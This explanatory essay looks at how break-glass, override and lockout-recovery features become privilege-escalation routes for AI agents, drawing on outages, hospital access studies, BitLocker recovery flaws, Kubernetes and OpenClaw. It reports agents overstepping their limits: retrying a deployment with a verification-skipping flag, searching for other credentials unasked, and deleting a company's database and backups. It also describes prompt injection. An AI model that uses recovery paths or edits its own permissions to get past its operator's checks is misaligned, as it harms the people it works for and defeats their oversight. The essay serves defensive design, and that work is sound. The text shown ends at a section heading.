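# Break-glass and lockout recovery features as privilege escalation paths in AI agents

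## Why administrators need a way back in, and what changes when an agent can use it

Break-glass access is emergency access to a computer system that bypasses the normal controls. It is named after fire alarms behind glass, which anyone can reach but nobody can use without leaving a trace. Organisations use it rarely and review each use afterwards. They need it in case of a lockout, when the legitimate administrators can no longer get in or change the settings. A recovery path is any feature, credential or procedure that restores their control. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, now work on many of the machines that have recovery paths. An agent that can use one may gain permissions that nobody meant to give it.

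Most lockouts have ordinary causes, such as an administrator forgetting a password, an outage at the outside service that handles logins, or a misconfigured second login factor. Commvault's *Break-glass account*, a documentation page from a maker of backup software, lists these as reasons for keeping one emergency account per company. The account is deliberately limited to the login configuration and user management. Its password changes at every login, and each login sends an email to the company's registered administrators.

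### When the repair tools fail too

Larger lockouts are harder to escape because the repair tools often depend on whatever broke. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram went offline for almost six hours, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to a single command run during routine maintenance. The command was meant to assess spare capacity on the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres, but it cut every backbone connection. An auditing tool should have stopped the command, but a bug let it through. The company's DNS servers, which translate web names into numeric addresses, then lost contact with the data centres and, as designed, stopped announcing themselves to the rest of the internet. This made them unreachable even though they were still running.

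Many of the internal tools the engineers now needed depended on DNS, which was down. The out-of-band network, a separate connection kept for such emergencies, was down too. Facebook sent people to the data centres, but its own security measures slowed them down, because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. Facebook still considered better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

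Cloudflare, which carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, had a similar problem on 18 November 2025. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), explained in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The larger file exceeded a fixed limit in the software that routes traffic, and the software crashed. Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, also failed, and the customer dashboard's login page relied on it. The dashboard mostly worked, but customers who were not already logged in could not reach it. When service came back, the backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard and reduced its availability for another fifty minutes.

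According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's security systems also kept its own staff from the tools they needed, and circular dependencies took some internal systems down with the network. At 13:05, 85 minutes before the main fix, engineers reduced the damage with a bypass that moved two services onto an older version of the routing software.

Cloudflare then made the opposite choice from Facebook. Only a handful of people had been able to use its break-glass paths, and those paths reached few tools. By May 2026 it had built backup authorisation for 18 key services and widened emergency access. Both choices are defensible. A recovery path has to bypass the login service's checks so that it works when that service is down, but every account that can use the path is another account to protect.

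Customers with an API token, a stored credential that programs use in place of a login, could still get into Cloudflare that day. Keeping such a token handy could help in another lockout, but it would also put the token within easy reach of any agent working on the same machine.

### Overrides, emergency modes and settings editors

Recovery features come in three kinds. An *override* is a command or flag that lets one action through a check that would have stopped it. For example, a shop manager can use a key at the till to approve a single refund above the cashier's limit. An *emergency mode* is a state in which a set of checks stays off until someone turns them back on. In many office buildings, the fire alarm releases the electric door locks, and the doors stay unlocked until somebody resets the panel. A *settings editor* is any tool, file or interface that people can use to change the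 system's security settings, such as the menu on a home burglar alarm where the householder adds a code or disables a sensor.

Overrides, emergency modes and settings editors all have counterparts in AI agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026 about the company's coding agent, mentions one of each. In one incident, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with a flag that skips verification, which is an override. Claude Code also has a launch option that turns off every permission prompt, which is effectively an emergency mode. By default, Anthropic blocks the agent from changing its own permission configuration. If the agent could make those changes, the configuration file would act as a settings editor.

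How long the effect lasts matters a good deal. An override ends with its one action, though that action may be irreversible. An emergency mode lasts until somebody remembers to turn it off. A changed setting can survive a restart, and it can enable both overrides and emergency modes. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that to learn whether a person can read a file, one must check the list of permitted readers, whether that person can change the list, whether they can change who may change it, and so on up. By the same reasoning, an agent that can write to its settings file has every permission the file can grant.

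### The agent and the software around it

A language model only produces text. The *harness* is the software around it that runs its tool calls and enforces its permissions. If the model outputs a request to delete a file, the harness can delete the file, block the request, or prompt a person for approval. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is entitled to set its limits. Some operators add a *sandbox*, an enforced boundary on what the agent's commands can read, write or reach. The *control plane* is the set of interfaces that configure and command the agent, such as its settings files, its chat commands and any network port that accepts commands for it. The documents, websites and code that the agent works on should be outside the control plane.

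*Privilege escalation* means gaining permissions beyond those granted. An agent does this when its ordinary tools give it access to its own control plane, for example when its permission to edit files also covers the file that lists its permissions.

Human approval is a weaker barrier than one might hope. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic says that users tire of the prompts and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier model judges the riskier actions instead of the user. By August 2026, auto mode was the default on several plans, as Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.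 The sample of 52 is small and the tests used an early version of the product, but if a classifier like this is the only guard on a recovery feature, agents will sometimes be able to use that feature without authorisation.

*Prompt injection* is text, placed in material the agent reads, that causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Databases can keep commands and data strictly apart, which programmers used to bring SQL injection under control. Language models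 have no such separation, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this.

### How the administrator's way in becomes the agent's

A recovery feature skips checks by design, so its safety depends on who can invoke it. Systems usually judge this by indirect signs, such as whether the command came from the administrator's account, from the same machine, or through a file that only the administrator can write. These signs used to be fairly reliable, because anyone who satisfied them was either the administrator or an intruder who had already taken over the machine and would gain little from the recovery feature.

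A coding agent commonly satisfies all of them. It "runs as you, with your filesystem permissions and your credentials", in the words of Docker, which sells software for isolating programs. File permissions that keep colleagues out of a settings file do not keep the agent out. A port that accepts connections only from the same machine will accept the agent's. (Some harnesses judge even this badly: in DeepSeek Harness, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026), the control plane took the caller's word for where a request came from, a flaw with a severity of 9.4 on the ten-point CVSS scale. A CVE is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability.)

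The agent also reads text written by strangers, such as web pages, emails, and comments in borrowed code. A stranger with no account on the machine can plant instructions in that text. If the model follows them and requests a tool call, the harness runs the call under the administrator's account. The call then passes the recovery feature's checks for a legitimate administrator, and the stranger gains whatever access the feature grants.

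Agents also make it harder to review break-glass access afterwards, a step meant to guard against misuse. In July 2026 Microsoft observed that teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mix of the two. After an incident, the logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised it. If the agent was using an administrator's identity, a log entry in that administrator's name is poor evidence that the administrator took the action.

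A sandbox can break this chain if the settings files, ports and override commands are all outside it. Whether they are depends on the product, and often on the version.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers have known this pattern as the confused deputy since 1988, when Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory that also held the company's billing records. The engineers wanted statistics on how people used the compiler, so they gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission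 to write there, and the billing information was lost.

The operating system checked the request and allowed it because the compiler had authority to write there. The user lacked that authority but didn't need it. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program with its own authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf.

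Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. It could refuse to write anywhere in the directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but soon some programs needed more than two. The rule for when a program might open a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and authorise its use. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give it a ticket for the debugging output, so a user without a ticket for the billing file could not send the output there.

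The compiler's code was correct when first written, and became wrong later, when somebody else added the licence. An agent's harness can go wrong the same way. A command that restores access is harmless enough while only people can type it, but not once the agent has a tool for entering commands.

An agent is a deputy that has the operator's authority but is poor at tracking whose wishes it is carrying out. David C calls language models "inherently confusable". A programmer can rewrite a compiler to declare which authority it is using, but no one can make a model reliably keep its sources apart, so the software around it has to separate them. David C favours a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an agent processing a stranger's email would have no recovery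 features, which seems right, but the rule would also prevent a fair amount of what people currently use agents for.

### What a recovery path does to the usual principles

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and engineers still teach them. Four of the principles are relevant to recovery, and a recovery path affects each of the four differently.

*Complete mediation* requires a check of authority on every access to every object. An override or emergency mode is designed to suspend this check openly. Yet Saltzer and Schroeder expressly extended the principle to recovery, start-up, shutdown and maintenance, and concluded that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. A recovery path can skip the ordinary check of whether the requester may perform an action, but it must still establish who the requester is. Tymshare's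 operating system checked every access and still lost the billing file, because it attributed the request to the wrong party.

*Least privilege* is the principle that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job needs. A recovery path also relaxes this principle, and its designer decides by how much. Commvault's emergency account can do little except repair logins, while a mode that turns off every permission prompt suspends the principle entirely.

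*Fail-safe defaults* means that access is denied unless a rule allows it. An allowlist follows this principle because it permits only what it names, while a denylist permits everything except what it names. An error in an allowlist tends to block something legitimate, and the person refused complains, but an error in a denylist tends to let something through without anyone noticing. An emergency mode reverses the default while it is active. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's alarmed emergency exit, which outsiders cannot open and insiders may use only in an emergency. This arrangement assumes that the people inside are there for ordinary reasons and would rather not set off the alarm. An agent is already inside and will not be deterred by the embarrassment of setting it off.

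*Separation of privilege* requires two keys, held apart, as with a bank deposit box, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Many recovery paths drop this requirement because the administrator who needs one may be working alone at night. They don't have to, and of the four principles this is the one most worth keeping, because it still works when the ordinary checks are off. The keys do have to be separate in practice. If one is a password in a file and the other is a confirmation button on the same screen, an agent that can read the file and click the button holds both.

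Saltzer and Schroeder also considered whether a reliable record of a break-in could stand in for preventing it. Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, which a thief can break into but not without leaving visible damage. They doubted this approach would work for computers, where a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the record. Break-glass access relies on such a record, and an emergency mode broad enough to include write access to the logs creates the same risk.

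### Three causes of misuse

An agent may misuse a recovery path because an outsider's text prompted it to, because it was trying to finish a task, or because a person made a mistake. The outcomes can look identical in a log, but each cause requires different precautions.

Instructions in an outsider's text are the prompt injection described earlier. The software developer Simon Willison worries about it more than about accidental damage by agents. That is reasonable where an agent reads a lot of unvetted material, because an attacker can deliberately aim for the worst available action.

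An agent can misuse a recovery path without being prompted by hostile text. Anthropic calls the most common form of this overeager behaviour, in which the agent is only trying to finish its task. The retry with the skip-verification flag was one example. An agent trying to complete a deployment can treat a failed check as an obstacle and a flag that skips it as a documented way around it. In another case, an agent met a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files and environment variables for other credentials. Anthropic also lists honest mistakes about how far an action will reach and a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, though it said in March 2026 that it did not see the latter in practice. In all three cases the request starts with the agent, so the designer of a recovery path cannot rely on a filter on incoming text to catch it.

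People mostly err by granting too much access and forgetting about it. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent an owner's or administrator's role to get a pilot going and never narrow it. It adds that temporary access with no expiry date becomes permanent in practice. An administrator who turns on an emergency mode for an afternoon and forgets to turn it off makes the same mistake.

These causes can also occur together. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of the car-rental software firm PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. By Crane's account, as ITPro relayed it, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem on its own initiative. It used a token that Crane had created for managing web domains. An analysis on SAP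 Community explains that tokens from the hosting provider, Railway, gave full control over everything in the account, including the ability to delete it, and that Crane had no warning of this. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Railway confirmed it later restored the data.

That token was not a recovery feature, but it similarly gave an agent that had met an obstacle access to far more authority than its task required. Filtering text for injected instructions would not have helped, because there were none. A better-behaved model might have stopped to ask. A token limited to web domains, which Crane believed he had created, would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did.

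## Emergency access in hospitals, operating systems and cloud platforms

The token that an agent used to delete PocketOS's database put no limit on what its holder could do. Designers of deliberate emergency access have tried several limits, including a log that someone reads afterwards, an integrity check on the recovery software, and a credential kept separate from daily work. This section starts with hospitals because researchers have studied how staff there actually used emergency access.

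### Breaking the glass in hospitals

Hospital record systems normally let staff open a patient's record only for a recognised reason, such as treating that patient. Lillian Rostad argued in the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules. In a crisis, access to information matters more than privacy, so clinicians need a way to bypass access control. Hospitals call this "breaking the glass".

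*Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass* (Preuveneers and Joosen, 2014) describes a typical version, which begins with a warning that the user is about to override patient security. The clinician enters a username, a password and a reason, and the record opens. The system then logs everything the clinician does and flags it as exceptional. Nobody has to approve the request, so the only real limit is the follow-up afterwards. Norwegian guidance, in *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, allows organisations to let authorised users grant themselves access, provided that they document the justification and follow up every use as a nonconformity, meaning a departure from the rules that somebody has to look into.

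Reviewing emergency access afterwards only works if such access is rare. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) checked whether it was, using the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. They found the uses too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Checking the log for misuse was infeasible, partly because it was so large and partly because staff had often picked a preset reason or typed an uninformative one.

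A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives figures for a Norwegian study that appears to be this one. Staff had used self-authorisation to open about half of some 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users had done so. The figures are rounded and second-hand, but even if they are somewhat inaccurate, staff were plainly not using the feature only for emergencies.

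Many of the uses were probably ordinary work that the access rules did not cover, so the finding does not mean that half the patients had a snooper in their records. In a Belgian example from Preuveneers and Joosen, a family doctor sees a patient while on call at an out-of-hours centre and later wants to discuss the case with the patient's own doctor. Since the first doctor is no longer on duty, they have to break the glass to read their own report, and the resulting log entry looks much like a snooper's. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that where staff had given informative reasons, those reasons indicated which needs the normal rules ought to cover, so that fewer people would need the exception.

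*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulated the logs of a large hospital and found that a complete audit of emergency access was unfeasible, and that checking even a few percent of the entries was a very large job. Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, examined four hospital trusts and found no systematic control or follow-up of employees' access to patient records. At two of the four, employees had lent each other usernames and passwords. A log entry made with a borrowed login points to the wrong person, which is arguably worse than having no entry.

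Software can review part of an access log. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) worked with a hospital log that grew by about four million entries in a week. Their method searches the hospital's database for an event that would explain each access, such as an appointment with the doctor who opened the record or a document that the doctor had added to it. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), such explanations could account for over 94% of accesses. At four million entries a week, the remainder could still be as many as 240,000. An access that has an explanation may also still be improper. Fabbri and LeFevre counted repeat access as a common explanation, so a snooper's first visit to a record would count as an explanation for the second.

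### Narrowing the exception

If reviewers can't keep up with the exceptions, hospitals can try to have fewer of them. Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, in *Regulating Exceptions in Healthcare using Policy Spaces*, proposed sorting requests into four groups:

- **Authorised accesses** are the ordinary ones that the normal rules permit.
- **Denied accesses** stay forbidden even when someone breaks the glass.
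- **Planned exceptions** are unusual but foreseeable, and each has its own conditions. For example, a nurse may read the record of another nurse's patient in an emergency, but only while on duty, and the system notifies the owner of the data.
- **Unplanned exceptions** are everything else. The system grants them and logs them for a supervisor.

The supervisor uses the log to improve the rules. In one example, an employee who cleans surgical equipment looks up a patient's disease to choose the right cleaning protocol. No rule covers this, so the system allows it as an unplanned exception. The supervisor sees that the request is reasonable and writes a rule for it, so later requests of the same kind are no longer exceptions. If the supervisor finds abuse instead, they can add a rule that denies such requests even in an emergency.

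The denied group is the most useful part of this design for an agent's recovery path. Most break-glass features have no such group, so anyone who invokes them gets access to everything. A designer could decide in advance that no emergency justifies certain actions, such as deleting backups or editing the audit log, and leave them out of the recovery path.

The unplanned group, on the other hand, is a poor model for agents. Ardagna and colleagues insist that the system must always grant these requests, because a delay could cost a patient's life. Being locked out of a coding agent rarely carries that risk, so an agent's recovery path can usually refuse anything its designer did not foresee and let the administrator find a slower way in.

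A more recent proposal, *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026), narrows what the override discloses. The patient's consent rules normally determine who may read what. In an emergency, a clinician submits a biometric identification of the patient and readings such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, rather than requesting a particular record. The system infers the patient's condition from those readings and releases only a "Clinical Brief", the parts of the record relevant to that condition. For an unconscious patient with a failing heart, it would release the cardiac history but not the psychiatric history, unless that was also relevant.

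Muslim and Grégoire tested this in simulations with synthetic data. The system withheld most of the irrelevant parts of the record and kept the essential ones. It is not yet known whether it would do so with real records in real emergencies, where the relevant detail is sometimes one nobody expected. The principle is still sound, because an override limited in this way does less damage when misused, whether by a curious colleague or an agent. Commvault's emergency account already follows this principle in a cruder way.

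### A recovery environment that can read the disk

Hospitals know which clinician is requesting emergency access, but operating system designers often can't count on knowing who is asking, because the user's login may have stopped working.

Windows protects data on a stolen laptop with BitLocker, which encrypts the disk. Windows also includes the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate copy of Windows that can start and attempt repairs when the main one fails. To repair a system on an encrypted disk, the recovery environment must be able to read and change that disk. It must also be available to users who can't log in, so anyone at the logon screen, including a thief, can start it.

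*BitUnlocker* (Leviev, 2025), a report on Leviev's work with Netanel Ben Simon at Microsoft, explains how Microsoft tried to keep recovery software available while protecting the encrypted disk. Microsoft moved the software to an unencrypted part of the disk so that people could reach it even if decryption failed. This meant a thief could alter the software, so Microsoft added an integrity check. At startup, the machine computes a hash of the recovery software, a kind of fingerprint, and compares it with a known good value. If they match, the machine unlocks the encrypted disk without user input. If the user then picks a risky tool, such as a command prompt, the recovery environment locks the disk again until the user enters a recovery key.

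This design gives genuine recovery software access to the disk without checking who is using the software. That is defensible as long as the software can do only harmless things, but anyone who finds a way to steer it can also get into the disk.

Before BitLocker, flaws in the Windows recovery environment hardly mattered, because exploiting them gave an attacker nothing beyond what physical possession of an unencrypted machine already provided. Once BitLocker encrypted the disk, the same flaws could offer a way around the encryption. Agents have similarly made it matter who on the machine can reach many recovery features.

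The recovery environment was vulnerable because, while it had the disk unlocked, it read several configuration files from unencrypted parts of the disk, where a thief could edit them. Leviev and Ben Simon found four flaws in how it handled these files.

CVE-2025-48804 allowed an attacker to start altered recovery software with the disk unlocked. The machine checked the hash of the genuine software but then ran whichever copy an unprotected file specified, without confirming that it was the copy it had checked.

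*CVE-2025-48800* concerned a feature for running antivirus scans from the recovery environment. The feature could run only programs that were already on the encrypted disk and carried an embedded signature from Microsoft or its hardware-certification scheme. About thirty programs qualified, including a debugging tool that can launch other programs. The recovery environment did not check what the tool launched, so an attacker could use it to bypass the allowlist and get a command prompt with the disk still unlocked.

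*CVE-2025-48003* also involved an allowlist. Windows adds an upgrade program to the list during an upgrade, but it failed to remove the program afterwards. The program contained a shortcut to a command prompt, which technicians use to investigate failed upgrades. An attacker could still reach that shortcut long after the upgrade. The fault was a temporary permission with no end date, much like the forgotten pilot permissions that Microsoft describes in its advice on agents.

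CVE-2025-48818 allowed an attacker to have the whole disk decrypted. The recovery environment trusted the configuration of the system it was repairing, on the reasonable assumption that a thief couldn't edit an encrypted disk. But when looking for that system, it searched an unencrypted partition before the correct one. An attacker could therefore supply a false configuration, which the system-reset feature would follow.

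Microsoft fixed all four vulnerabilities in its July 2025 security updates. Leviev doesn't describe the code changes but recommends two further protections. One is to require a PIN before the machine starts, so that unlocking again depends on a secret a person knows. The other is a mechanism that stops attackers from replacing current startup components with older, vulnerable versions.

The advice about older versions turned out to be sound. *New “BitUnlocker” attack targeting BitLocker encryption on Windows 11 discovered* describes a tool that uses such a downgrade to get into patched machines, and links it to CVE-2025-48804. heise online's *Attack bypasses BitLocker using Windows Recovery Environment* reports what seems to be the same attack and credits it to researchers at the security firm Intrinsec. Fixing a recovery tool does limited good while the machine still accepts the vulnerable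 version. But administrators had some reason to put off the downgrade protection. One commented under Leviev's post that the procedure was long and error-prone, and that they had been afraid it would lock them out by leaving their machine unable to start.

In May 2026, an anonymous researcher disclosed another flaw, YellowKey, a BitLocker bypass that exists only in the recovery environment (The Hacker News, 2026). ThaiCERT's *Researchers Disclose New GreatXML Vulnerability That May Bypass BitLocker Protections* describes another from the same researcher, for which Microsoft had no fix at the time. Microsoft has a skilled team working on this and had designed three separate protections, so the continuing flaws suggest that a recovery path that unlocks everything for trusted software is very hard to secure.

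None of these attacks involves an agent, and an agent would rarely have physical access to a laptop. But the same faults could easily occur in an agent harness. Developers who build a recovery mode for an agent should list every file the mode reads while the usual checks are off and identify which ones the agent can write to.

### Kubernetes puts the key in a separate file

Kubernetes runs software across a cluster, a group of machines managed as one, and uses role-based access control to determine what each user may do. An administrator who sets up a cluster with the tool kubeadm receives a credential in a file called admin.conf. Until late 2023, this credential belonged to a built-in group whose members bypass role-based access control.

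So the credential that people used every day was also the break-glass credential. Kubernetes can't revoke an individual certificate. If someone stole the file, administrators could take its permissions away only by replacing the cluster's certificate authority, the signing key behind all of its certificates.

Kubernetes' *KEP-4214* (2023), a design proposal by the project's developers, split the credential in two. The new admin.conf still gives full control of the cluster, but through an ordinary role that an administrator can withdraw. The credential that bypasses the role system moved to a separate file, super-admin.conf, for restoring a cluster after another administrator has damaged it. The developers designed kubeadm to work without this second file so that the file's owner can store it safely off the machine. They considered making the change optional but decided against it because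 they thought users should preferably not be able to opt out of a security improvement. raesene's security blog post *When is admin not admin* (2024) confirmed that the change had shipped by showing that a new admin.conf no longer belonged to the unrestricted group.

Even after the split, a thief with the new admin.conf can do nearly everything they could have done with the old one until somebody notices. But an administrator can now cut the thief off without replacing the certificate authority. The operator of an agent that works with admin.conf therefore has a reliable way to stop it, but preventing the first bad action requires giving the agent a narrower role from the start.

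kubeadm writes super-admin.conf to the machine where the administrator set up the cluster, and the file stays there unless someone moves it. That machine normally also holds the certificate authority's key. The developers acknowledge that if admin.conf has leaked from such a machine, the key may have leaked too, which would compromise the entire cluster. Moving super-admin.conf to a safe therefore helps only if the agent has no access to the machine that holds the key. This is true of an agent running on a developer's laptop with a limited credential, but not of one with administrator rights on the cluster's managing machine.

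### Google lets the deployer declare an emergency

Google's Binary Authorization service checks software before it runs on Google Cloud. The customer sets a policy, such as requiring an approved build system's signature on every container image (a package holding a program and what it needs to run). The service blocks images that violate the policy.

Google Cloud's Binary Authorization also has an override called breakglass. The person deploying the software marks the deployment as an emergency, and the image runs even if it violates the policy. No second person has to approve it. Google Cloud records the event in its audit logs, and customers can set up alerts for these entries.

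The override lets the engineer on duty deploy an urgent security fix even if the signing system fails. But the people who can use it are the same people the check is supposed to restrain. Under the Kubernetes design, an ordinary user would first have to obtain the break-glass credential, whereas with Binary Authorization everyone who can deploy already has the override, and the log is the safeguard.

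### Whether a log would restrain an agent

Logging deters misuse but doesn't block it, so it depends on users fearing that they will be found out. A nurse tempted to look up a neighbour's record knows that the log entry will carry her name and that she could lose her job. An engineer who skips a signature check to save ten minutes may have to explain it to a manager the next morning.

An agent has no job to lose, but it may well use the override more carefully if the designer tells it that the company logs and reviews every use. That caution depends on the particular model and prompt, and it may not last into the next version or through a long effort to fix a failing deployment. Prompt injection weakens the deterrent further, because the outsider who wrote the instructions doesn't appear in the log and has little to fear from it.

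The log entry is also less informative. When an agent acts under an administrator's identity, it is unclear who acted, as with the borrowed passwords in the Norwegian hospitals. Rostad and Edsberg found that hurried clinicians entered useless text in the reason field, but a reviewer could at least see from it that something needed a closer look. A language model can produce a specific and plausible reason every time, whether or not it is true, and a reviewer would struggle to tell the difference.

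Speed is a further problem. Reviewing the log the next day would have explained the deletion at PocketOS without preventing any of it.

A log may still make operators more careful about which agents they allow to deploy, because operators are people or companies and fear being found out. An agent is also easier to record than a clinician, since the harness can keep a copy of every tool call. Software can also monitor the log and suspend the agent's credentials within seconds of a suspicious entry. This could be quite effective, but it is not deterrence, and it depends on the monitor being fast enough and the agent having no access to the monitor.

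Another option is to make the emergency action reversible. Preuveneers and Joosen credit Povey as one of the first to argue for break-glass access. Povey's version allowed people to exceed their permissions if they acknowledged that they were doing so, but only in reversible transactions. This approach doesn't depend on fear of consequences, so it suits agents better than the log alone. An administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup, but many actions can't be undone, such as sending a customer list outside the company.

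With a service like Binary Authorization, an operator who gives an agent permission to deploy also gives it permission to skip the check, unless they block the override separately. Operators should block it, since a person can declare an emergency if one comes up.

### What the NIST controls require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, which federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. Two of its entries deal directly with emergency access.

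*AC-3(10)* covers audited override of access control mechanisms. An organisation that adopts it defines which roles may override an automated access check and under what conditions, and it records each override. NIST's examples are a threat to human life and an event that threatens the organisation's ability to carry out critical work. The control is optional in that NIST does not include it in its low, moderate or high baseline, the standard sets of controls for systems of different sensitivity.

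Unlike a feature that relies on the log alone, AC-3(10) requires the organisation to decide before any emergency which conditions justify an override and which roles may use it. In the Norwegian hospitals, almost any clinician could claim to meet the condition, so it excluded almost nobody. With agents, the role needs more care than the condition. If the organisation names "system administrators" as the role, and an agent runs in an administrator's session, the software will treat the agent as holding that role. The definition therefore has to specify a person, and the system needs a way to check that a person is there.

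NIST control AC-2(2) requires systems to automatically disable or remove temporary and emergency accounts after a period that the organisation sets. NIST explains that this should happen on a schedule rather than at the administrator's convenience. The control is part of the moderate and high baselines. If Microsoft had applied the same idea to allowlist entries, that would have dealt with the sort of fault behind CVE-2025-48003, in which a permission remained after the upgrade that had required it.

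NIST distinguishes emergency accounts from accounts of last resort. An organisation creates an emergency account quickly during a crisis, possibly without the normal approvals, and the account should expire. An account of last resort is permanent and kept for when all other access fails. Examples are the root user of an Amazon Web Services account and, despite their name, the emergency accounts that Microsoft recommends for its Entra login service. NIST exempts accounts of last resort from automatic removal. An organisation that confuses the two types and lets its last-resort account expire will probably discover the mistake during a lockout, when it needs the account.

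Expiry times for emergency accounts are also set with human speed in mind. A four-hour account gives an engineer time to finish the repair and limits the harm if they forget to close it. An agent can take thousands of actions in those four hours. If an agent might gain access to such an account, limiting the number or type of actions would probably give more protection than limiting the time.

### Attacks on the emergency trigger

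All of these designs rely on the emergency being real. An attacker who can fake or cause one may not need to get past the ordinary checks, because the system will suspend them.

*Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (Mosenia, 2017), a Princeton doctoral thesis, examines emergency responses in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment based on sensor readings. Many such systems have a safety unit that detects dangers such as fire and flooding, then either warns people or takes direct control of the equipment. Mosenia showed that design flaws in these safety mechanisms let an attacker trigger the emergency response when there was no emergency, and demonstrated such attacks against home automation and industrial systems.

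The thesis lists overriding access control among the possible consequences, alongside danger to life and economic damage. For example, if a fire alarm releases a building's electric locks, a burglar can get in by triggering the alarm. The thesis also lists what Mosenia calls unintended ignorance, in which people who have experienced many false alarms tend to stop paying attention to them and so miss a real one.

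Muslim and Grégoire's hospital system would face this problem too. It opens records based on physiological readings, so anyone who could falsify the readings for a condition could obtain the records that go with it. They specify that the readings must be authenticated, which helps against forged messages but not if a genuine sensor is measuring the wrong thing or the wrong patient.

An agent complicates this because it may cause the emergency by accident. The outages at Facebook and Cloudflare both began with ordinary administrative work of a kind that companies now give to agents. A recovery path might open automatically whenever the login service stops responding. If an agent crashed that service during maintenance, it would be working on a system with relaxed checks, just when it had an obvious problem to fix and its administrators were locked out. A failed login service is a good reason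 for a person to open the recovery path, but the failure alone should not open it.

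## Settings an agent can edit

An agent that can edit the setting that imposes a check can get past the check even when there is no emergency. Many agent products let agents edit some of these settings, usually to save users work.

### Why agents get to change their own settings

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and message through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to its documentation from late November 2026, it has a built-in helper agent for setup, repair and configuration. Users can ask the helper in plain language to connect Slack, install a plugin, switch models or restart the software. Their ordinary agents can also pass requests to the helper, so a user can add a plugin from Telegram without opening a terminal.

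This can be safer than editing a configuration file by hand. The helper works through a fixed set of operations, checks the configuration after each change and keeps a record. It is also useful to people who are away from the machine, for whom a chat message may be the only practical way to fix a bad setting. (For times when the ordinary agent has stopped working, OpenClaw has a separate rescue helper that uses no model.)

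An agent that edits settings can also cause a lockout. OpenClaw's gateway is the central program that connects agents to messaging apps and tools. Changing its address or password could cut off the conversation where the user asked for the change, so OpenClaw's helper saves the change but doesn't apply it until the user restarts the gateway. The helper also won't run OpenClaw's automatic repairs, because they could rewrite the model connection the helper is running on.

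Settings that govern approval or sandboxing act as permissions, unlike preferences such as display language, because an agent that can edit them can grant itself whatever they control. One OpenClaw setting determines whether the software blocks an agent's commands, asks a person about them or runs them without asking. Another approves every file write and shell command in certain sessions, and OpenClaw's documentation describes it as the "break-glass equivalent" of running without prompts. An agent that could edit this setting could turn on an emergency mode for itself.

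A permission can change even when nobody edits a setting. OpenClaw's release notes for *v2026.9.2* warned people who run several agents on one gateway that the update changed the default for certain settings. If the configuration omitted them, agents with the relevant tools could now read and search other agents' conversations, including those of other users. Operators who had never touched these settings granted this access by installing the update, unless they read the notes first.

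### The OpenClaw advisories of spring 2026

Between 3 April and 5 May 2026, OpenClaw published three advisories about agents changing settings that should have been the operator's alone.

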